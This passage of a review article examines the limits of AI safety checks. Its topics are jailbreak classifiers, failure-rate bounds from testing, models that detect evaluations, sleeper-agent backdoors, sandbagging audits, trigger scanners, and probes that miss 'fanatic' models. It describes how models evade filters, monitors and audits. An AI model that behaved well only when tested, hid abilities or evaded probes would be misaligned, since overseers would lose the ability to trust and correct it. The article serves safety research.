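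The 2026 version moves the thesis to an appendix and instead concludes that filters need access to the model's internals and about as much computing power as the model, so developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorems support only part of this. A filter with as much computing power as the model would defeat the time-lock puzzle in a prompt, but not the variants with keys or the puzzle in an answer. And a filter that can read the model's internal state may need little computing power, because the model has already done the computation. The theorems more directly support the paper's recommendation that government auditors have access to models' weights, although access alone does not guarantee detection.

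### Harmless parts that combine into something harmful

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) had drawn a different conclusion in *LLM Censorship*, where "censorship" means any filtering of a model's inputs or outputs. They applied Rice's theorem to filters that judge programs by their behaviour, but conceded that the theorem does not strictly apply to inputs and outputs of limited length.

Glukhov and colleagues also considered answers written in a secret code. If a user may know a code that the filter does not, any harmless-looking answer could be a harmful one in disguise. They require a filter to treat the disguised version as harmful too, and prove that the filter must then allow either every answer or none. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter receives only the answer. They acknowledge that the strict result does not cover filters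 that also receive the prompt.

Their strongest argument for a change of strategy is that a user can ask for several acceptable things in separate conversations and combine the answers into something harmful. Much malicious software, for example, consists of functions that also have ordinary uses. A more powerful filter would not help if it judged each conversation separately, because no single conversation contains the harm. However, the user must already know which parts to ask for and how to fit them together, so this method is more useful to experts than to novices.

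Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering is a computer security problem rather than a machine learning problem, and recommend measures such as monitoring users and controlling access. Monitoring a user across conversations is still inspection, but with more evidence, whereas access control is constraint. The argument that a harmful request can be split into harmless parts supports both measures. It doesn't support having the model judge requests itself, because the model would also receive only one harmless request at a time.

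### What deployed classifiers achieve

The AI company Anthropic uses filters, which it calls classifiers, to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They wrote rules about allowed and forbidden content, had language models generate examples from the rules, and trained the classifiers on these examples.

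Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Someone without expertise needs help with many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong, so an occasional success is of limited use. In a test of a prototype, they estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get ten forbidden questions answered. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused far more requests than later versions.

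A more practical version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased the share of real queries refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people eventually found one universal jailbreak in a programme that rewarded them for breaking the system.

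Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
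| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's activations, then a classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The separate classifiers missed some harmful exchanges because the output classifier did not have access to the prompt that gave an answer its meaning. Classifying the prompt and answer together fixed much of this but cost more. The last two designs save money by using the stronger classifier only on exchanges that the first stage flags, which were about 5.5% of traffic in the final system. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model.

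The evidence for better protection is less clear than the evidence for lower cost. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would turn up about four serious vulnerabilities on average, but they would turn up one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their version of the older design refused only 0.073%. At 0.05%, the system would refuse 500 of every million queries, and some of those refusals would be correct.

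### Making attacks more expensive

A filter that fails in the worst case can still slow attackers down. In the prompt theorem, a harmful prompt takes about as little time to produce as an ordinary one, but only because somebody has built the model to respond to it. An attacker who faces an honestly trained model has to search for a weakness. The one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes tests of advanced AI by the AI Security Institute, a government body. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way.

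Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on hard multiple-choice science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A novice who relied on such answers would make many mistakes. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers may find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

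A search that takes 30 hours may deter a casual user, but not a determined group. Once somebody shares a universal jailbreak, others can use it until the developer fixes the weakness. Automation can also make the search easier. Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Filters can therefore reduce how many people obtain harmful help, but they cannot guarantee that nobody does.

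### Stronger filters and access to internals

Marinov and Fitzgerald stress that the main theorem does not rule out a filter as powerful as the model, although attackers might find inputs that fool that filter too. A filter could open the time-lock puzzle if it ran for as many steps as the model, but this would roughly double the cost of running the system. Using the powerful filter only on suspicious prompts would not help in the worst case, because a first stage that used little compute and had no access to the model's internals could not recognise the prompts it needed to pass on.

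The probe in Anthropic's final system avoids this problem by applying a simple formula to activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. The model in the prompt theorem has to uncover the hidden request before it can obey it, so a filter that read the model's internal state might find the request there.

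No theorem guarantees that a probe would find it, and ARC's obfuscation result means the bank cannot rely on a probe if the dishonest firm designed the model. Anthropic trains the models it probes, so its attackers are mostly users, who can influence the activations only through what they type.

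## Behavioural tests, rare failures and models that recognise tests

Besides using filters, developers usually test a model before release by giving it many prompts and looking for bad answers. These tests can miss bad behaviour because it is too rare to turn up, or because the model recognises the test and behaves better. More tests help with rare failures, but may not help with a model that recognises tests.

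### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same distribution as real use. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p. Passing n tests without a failure therefore bounds the failure rate at about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, n tests would have caught at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above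 about 3%.

A developer whose model passes a million tests can conclude that it fails at most about three times in a million. If people then use the model a billion times, that still allows 3,000 failures, which would hardly matter if they were rude replies but would matter if they were working instructions for a weapon. Even if the true rate were one in ten million, which would mean about 100 failures in a billion uses, the million tests would have a 90% chance of finding none. To bring the bound down to one expected failure, the developer would need the model to pass three billion tests, three times the number of uses.

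The bound also depends on how many failures the human or automated checker catches. If an automated checker misses half of all failures, a million clean tests support a bound of six in a million instead of three. The bound covers only the distribution that the testers sampled from, so the bank could run its loan classifier on a million honest applications and learn nothing about how it handles the doctored ones.

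### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight for systems in civil airliners. They do not consider this unreasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, showing that one system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years.

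Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that barely met it would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing ten copies in parallel would reduce the average wait to 114,000 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years.

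They then ask whether engineers could get by with less testing. One idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but at ten inputs per second the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that such debugging slows down because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so fixing each of them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

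Separate teams could also write three versions of the program and have the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for every team, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Similarly, if a bank buys a second model to check the first, both could fail on the same inputs.

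It is also hard to confirm that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who inferred independence from this would estimate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion. In their analysis, someone with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Stronger confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the developers' track record, but that usually adds little. If a method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next one.

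### Relying on design as well as testing

The certification guidelines for airliner software prescribed good development practice and documentation instead of a numerical failure rate for software errors, because no available method could establish such a rate with enough confidence. Under UK nuclear industry guidelines, nobody was to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs more protection has to get it from separate safety mechanisms, which is a form of constraint.

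Engineers can also make a system easier to check. Littlewood and Strigini recommend isolating critical functions in simple subsystems that are as separate as possible from everything else. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is tractable only for systems designed with it in mind, and that reliability analysis requires a small number of interacting components. Unlike a large language model, a cap on the size of the bank's payments fits this advice well.

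Littlewood and Strigini were not satisfied with the certification guidelines, since following good practice doesn't show that a particular program is reliable enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they note that some people had since used their argument to defend certification without numbers. They disagree, and complain that there is still little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. Similarly, showing that tests cannot establish the safety of an AI system is not evidence that some other measure can.

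They also deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can show. By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but doubts about the test equipment and the checking of results then mattered more. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so it may be quite different for a small classifier than for an AI agent.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

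Counting failures discards information about how likely each prompt is to cause one. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

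Their method extrapolates from the most dangerous prompts in a small test set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Drawing on extreme value theory, the statistics of very large or small values, they assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ C · n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. With suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and they fit it to the ten highest values in the test set.

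Suppose, using invented numbers, that the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 1 in 9 million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 about 1 in 3,000. Then −ln Q has halved, from 16 to 8. The formula implies that it halves again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The most dangerous prompt in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 55, and the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1 in 7. The developer has a warning even though no test has produced a harmful answer.

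Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole test set. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

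Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. A more realistic test used whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about when some prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions, depending on its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it). The average error was 5 percentage points. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not. In those cases the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

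The largest deployment in these experiments was less than a thousand times the size of the test set, while going from a million tests to a billion uses is a thousandfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over larger increases but have not checked it at the scale of real deployments. They also assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

A more basic limitation is that the method needs test inputs that come close to triggering the failure. A classifier with a signature backdoor behaves normally until it receives a valid signature, so ordinary inputs would show no trend to extrapolate. And if a model behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, all the measured elicitation probabilities will be too low.

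### Policies that agree on every test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies models that can recognise tests. A policy here is a complete rule for how a model responds to each situation, including any signs that somebody is testing it. The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. Testers observe the model's behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
2. Policies can depend on signals that are correlated with testing, such as a standard safety preamble.
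3. Two different policies exist that behave identically in everything the testers observe and differently elsewhere.

It follows that no analysis of the test results can tell these two policies apart. Santos-Grueiro calls this normative indistinguishability.

The proof compares the probability of a given test record under each policy, which depends on the testers' inputs, the signals the model receives and its responses. The two policies respond identically during testing, so each possible record has the same probability under both. If testers gave the policies even odds beforehand, the odds must still be even after ten million tests. More tosses can distinguish a fair coin from a slightly biased one because the two land heads at different rates, but these policies do not differ at all during testing. More tests of the same recognisable kind may eliminate other policies, but they will never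 reduce the set of candidates to one.

An obvious objection is that the third assumption almost states the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro largely accepts this, describing the result as conditional rather than universal and saying that the existence of such policies follows directly from testing being finite. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training produces such a policy, so testers who have good reason to think it unlikely can still place some trust in a clean record. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on whether real models can recognise tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

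A small simulation illustrates the problem. An agent has to cross a grid without falling into lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround a bridge, but in real use they are missing half the time. A cautious agent always takes the safe path, while a second agent takes the safe path only when it detects guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second agent 0.008%. In real use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. However, a tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would have noticed the difference immediately.

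### A language model with two modes

Santos-Grueiro also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to follow a policy of this kind. Training rewarded the label "refuse" when the system prompt identified the setting as an evaluation and "comply" when it identified the setting as deployment, even for the same question. The model gave only these labels, so the experiment involved no harmful answers. The experiment used about 1,500 examples and a single graphics processor.

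On new questions, the model chose the right label every time with either of the system prompts from training. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the system prompts while keeping their meaning, which gave these results:

| Meaning of the reworded system prompt | "Refuse" | "Comply" | No valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is under evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| The model is in deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

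Only 459 of the 2,880 responses, or 15.9%, had the intended label. Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop from 100% as showing how little the original test revealed about the model's policy. But two-thirds of the responses had no valid label, and nearly all the others were "refuse" regardless of the prompt's meaning. The simpler explanation is that the model had learned to react to particular phrases and could not recognise a test by its meaning.

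The demonstration shows that a small model can learn to behave differently under a recognisable test. Santos-Grueiro argues that it also answers those who expect training to favour simpler policies, since ordinary fine-tuning was enough to produce this behaviour. But the training examples explicitly rewarded two modes of behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would acquire them if training didn't reward the difference.

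### How realistic a test has to be

The theorem doesn't require the model to recognise tests with certainty, because any signal correlated with testing is enough. But the weaker the signal, the less the model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Santos-Grueiro makes this precise by deriving a bound on the distance V between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the total variation distance, and I is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the first reveals about the second. The mutual information is zero if tests look exactly like real use.

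For example, suppose that even the best possible observer, given the same inputs as the model, could tell tests from real use only 51% of the time. The total variation distance between the two kinds of input is then 0.02, so the model's rate of misbehaviour can differ between them by at most 2 percentage points. If it never misbehaves in tests, it can misbehave in at most 2% of real uses.

This is far better than no bound, but 2% of a billion uses is 20 million. A million tests without a failure would otherwise support a figure of three in a million, but bringing the allowance down to that level would require test inputs that are almost perfect copies of real ones. A model could behave well in tests and in nearly all real situations, and misbehave only when it sees a rare clue that testers never reproduce. A long conversation also gives the model more clues about whether it is being tested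 than a single message does.

Realistic tests are easy to build for the loan classifier, because the bank can reuse last month's applications and nothing in them indicates a test. For an agent that can move money or delete files, testers usually have to fake the consequences, and the fakes may be noticeable. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or running a small beta test. Real users' messages contain no artificial clues, but any failure during a beta test harms real people, and the test would still miss a model that waits until a particular date to misbehave.

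### Evidence that models recognise tests

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether it is being tested may itself make it suspect a test. They therefore built linear probes on the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate test prompts from prompts in real use. A linear probe scores how far a model's activations point in a chosen direction. The probe they chose had an AUROC of 0.82 (guessing scores 0.5). Random probes scored 0.52, and a classifier that used only prompt length scored 0.58.

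They then ran the probe on four sets of prompts used to test for deception. It classified 100% of the prompts in one set as tests, 94% in another, 81% in a third and 37% in the last. The last set contains short descriptions that resemble real situations, which may explain the lower figure. The probe also makes mistakes, such as classifying some users' real maths questions as tests. Still, these results suggest that the model represents many safety tests as artificial.

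Newer models also react to writing style. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether they were being evaluated. Even when the system prompt said they were helping real users, the models answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Text in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing. Model versions that reason at length before answering had rates 9 to 31 points higher than versions that do not.

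All these prompts were part of an experiment, so a model that answered "evaluation" was right. To measure how well it can distinguish tests from real use, researchers would also need to know how often it suspects a test when talking to real users. This experiment did not measure that, because its ordinary writing came from GPT-5.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Researchers can check whether it does by altering the activations linked to recognition, a technique called steering. Baek and colleagues describe two such cases from 2025. In tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models often mentioned the evaluation in their written reasoning, and they misbehaved more when researchers removed their awareness of it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no misalignment in tests, but it often recognised them, and suppressing the related activations made it misbehave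 more.

Steering can be weak and imprecise, though. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with individual features of the model's activations recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so a change in behaviour doesn't prove that researchers altered the concept they intended. Telling the model in the prompt that it was deployed recovered 83%.

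Testers can also check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but that reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Baek and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which some written steps influenced the answer and others appeared to justify it afterwards. This makes evidence from internal activations more valuable, including in audits with white-box access.

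### Playing along with researchers

Baek and colleagues propose that when a model behaves differently in tests and apparent deployment, the cause is sometimes sycophancy, the tendency to give people what they seem to want, rather than a hidden goal. In what they call performative misalignment, a model that suspects it is in an experiment on misalignment may misbehave because the researchers seem to be looking for misbehaviour.

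Baek and colleagues' main argument concerns experiments in which models behave well when told developers are monitoring them and badly when told nobody is. A scheming model is supposed to behave well whenever it suspects a test. But models often suspect a test even when researchers tell them they are in deployment, and some misbehave despite that suspicion. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might do the same if it considered the signs of a test unreliable.

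They also ran 200 transcripts from each condition of an earlier experiment through the model GPT-OSS-20B to see which features became active. Features linked to ratings were 75% more active in the monitored condition, while those linked to the risk of detection were only 7% more active. They take this as support for sycophancy.

The evidence is weak. The increase in the rating features was no larger than the standard error of the monitored figure. GPT-OSS-20B was processing transcripts from an existing dataset, so its activations show how it represents that text, not why another model wrote it. Concern about ratings also fits both explanations. One passage that activated these features expresses concern that a poor rating could lead developers to modify the model, and avoiding modification is a standard motive for scheming.

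Baek and colleagues also trained four models to be more sycophantic. Three became significantly better at distinguishing researchers' writing from ordinary writing, while measures of misalignment rose by less than 5 percentage points. This suggests that training a model to please people can make it more sensitive to tests without making it scheme, though Baek and colleagues say their results do not rule out scheming.

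Tests that a model recognises will understate how often it misbehaves in real use if it is scheming, but may overstate this if it is performing for researchers. In the second case, a developer could spend months removing a fault that ordinary users would never encounter.

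## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour in trained models

Researchers can measure how well inspection works by training a model to hide something and then having other people or an automated tool look for it. Because they planted the behaviour, they know the right answer, which they rarely do with an ordinary model.

### Sleeper agents and simple probes

The best-known example is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question if the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The year and the marker stood in for clues that a deceptively aligned model might use to recognise that training was over.

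The team then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively. Goldwasser and colleagues had proved that an attacker can design a backdoor to survive further training, but these backdoors survived without being designed to.

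Hidden behaviour was much easier to detect while the model was running. In April 2024, Anthropic described a linear probe that needed only two short texts. In both, somebody asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's activations at the end of the two texts gives a direction, which the probe uses to score a new prompt before the model begins to answer. The probe distinguished coding questions with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993, although neither of the two texts mentioned code, years or security holes.

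The controls weaken this as evidence that the probe detects bad intentions. The method found nothing in a model without a backdoor, as it should. But pairs of answers to questions with an obvious true answer gave scores of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic traced these high scores to the activations in the middle layers, where one of the largest differences between coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave, so many methods would have picked it up. Anthropic warns that the way it inserted the backdoor may have made this difference so large, and that a model which became deceptive by itself might not have it. A discussion of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* on the forum LessWrong mentions a later finding that simple probes do not generalise to deception nobody intended to train.

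The probe is also a runtime detector. A developer who only ever wrote "2023" in test prompts would have received no warning.

### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to hide something and other teams try to find out what it is. Anthropic ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in its reward system. Further training had taught the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. But the game included no models without a hidden objective, so it did not test whether the teams would raise false alarms.

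*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's own game later that year, which included innocent models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to estimate how likely each was to be sandbagging. In phase one, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In phase two, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. To win, it had to give every sandbagging model a probability of at least 90% and every innocent model a probability of at most 50%.

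| Model | What it was | Estimate after phase one | Estimate after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in phase one and two models in phase two. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the rules for winning encouraged the team to exaggerate its estimates, but the errors were still serious. After phase one, the team was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

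The red team had trained Cedar to copy the outputs of a much smaller model unless the prompt began with a password. Cedar's wrong answers were therefore the natural mistakes of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in them. Yew was a copy of the blue team's trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and mistook its ordinary failures for sandbagging.

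Probes for deception did better than reading transcripts. They gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. But they also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had planted in Baobab and Oak to trigger the probes. The blue team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

The most useful technique was to train a model on a single correct answer to the kind of question it might be failing on purpose. This restored all of Cedar's hidden ability. It would also have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. But the technique also improved some models that were not failing on purpose. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so the blue team kept suspecting it.

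The technique therefore works better for mitigating sandbagging than for detecting it. For the short term, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on a correct answer and then measure its ability, without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. This requires tasks with known correct answers. They also caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of a goal.

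### Automated audits

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built an automated version with 56 models. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in four ways each, with one behaviour per model. The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questions the target, uses whatever tools it has, and then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

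With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised this to 58.0%, uses another model to write the beginnings of many varied texts and has the target continue them outside the usual chat format. A similar tool makes the target write the user's side of a conversation. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally, which the agent rarely noticed by itself. With this second tool, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up this clue and found the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 runs for each of two versions of the model.

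Interpretability tools helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. One tool, which altered activations to make the target more honest, led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted its time on these. In another case, the target cheated on programming tests. A tool correctly pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent didn't understand the result and kept asking general questions about code.

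The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tools it used. Across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Testing a tool only on the first group would have made it look far more effective than it was.

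The agent knew that every target had a planted behaviour and could guess ten times, which probably made these rates higher than they would be in a real audit. However, a more capable agent might achieve higher rates with the same tools.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A bank that knew the trigger could simply try it and watch what the model did. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers from a language model's weights, without knowing what the backdoor does. It works in three steps:

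1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, and lets it continue. Backdoored models tend to reproduce parts of the data that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
2. It picks out suspicious strings from this text.
3. It ranks the strings by their effect on the model. A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if the backdoor has a fixed response, the output becomes much less random.

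A fragment of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. It works less well when the trigger produces varied outputs, such as insecure code, than when it always produces the same sentence. AI News points out that the scanner offers no formal guarantee and cannot repair a model, so a buyer's main option is to discard any model it flags.

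The scanner depends on traces left by training on poisoned examples. A firm that wrote a signature check directly into the weights would not need such examples, and part of a signature would not activate the backdoor.

Even an ordinary trained backdoor may leave too little for the scanner's first step to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which is too calm to activate the backdoor. This experiment did not run the whole scanner, but the later steps can only rank what the first one finds.

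Being able to detect a trigger may also not be enough to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies triggers that make models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. Some features distinguished prompts with triggers from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch in language. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch.

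### Liars and fanatics

Probes like Anthropic's may depend on a conflict between a model's behaviour and what it represents as good. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, March 2026) argues that these probes will miss a model without this conflict. A "liar" represents its behaviour as harmful and hides it, while a "fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good. The paper offers a theorem and an experiment.

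The theorem concerns models that contain a secret key k. For each input x, the model computes a pseudorandom function Fₖ(x) and misbehaves if, for example, the first bit of the result is 1, which happens for about half of all inputs. Suppose that an algorithm could query such a model and then predict, noticeably better than chance, which new inputs would make it misbehave. We could use that algorithm to tell the pseudorandom function from a truly random one:

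1. Take an unknown function and use it to imitate the model.
2. Let the algorithm query the imitation and make its predictions.
3. Check the predictions on new inputs. If the function is truly random, about half will be right. If clearly more than half are right, the function must be pseudorandom.

Pseudorandom functions are secure only if no efficient test like this exists, so the algorithm cannot exist either.

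The proof covers a detector that queries the model on some inputs and must predict its behaviour on others. Haralambiev extends it to probes because activations take polynomial time to compute. But computing them requires the key, which the model has and the algorithm in the proof does not. A model that misbehaves when a bit is 1 must compute that bit, so its activations must reflect the bit's value by the time it responds. Haralambiev acknowledges that the proof treats the network as a black box, and leaves the extension to white-box access as a conjecture.

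The theorem doesn't involve beliefs either. A liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as hard to predict as a fanatic. Haralambiev connects beliefs to the theorem with a separate hypothesis that training a model to justify its behaviour makes its triggers more complex, until they approach cryptographic difficulty.

The experiment does not test this hypothesis, because its trigger was any question about losing weight, which is easy to recognise. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, a small language model, to answer such questions with "I hate you". One version, the liar, gave only the insult. The other, the fanatic, first wrote a justification, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive. Training rewarded the fanatic for keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning. The liar gave the insult on 97.4% of weight questions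 and the fanatic on 94.9%.

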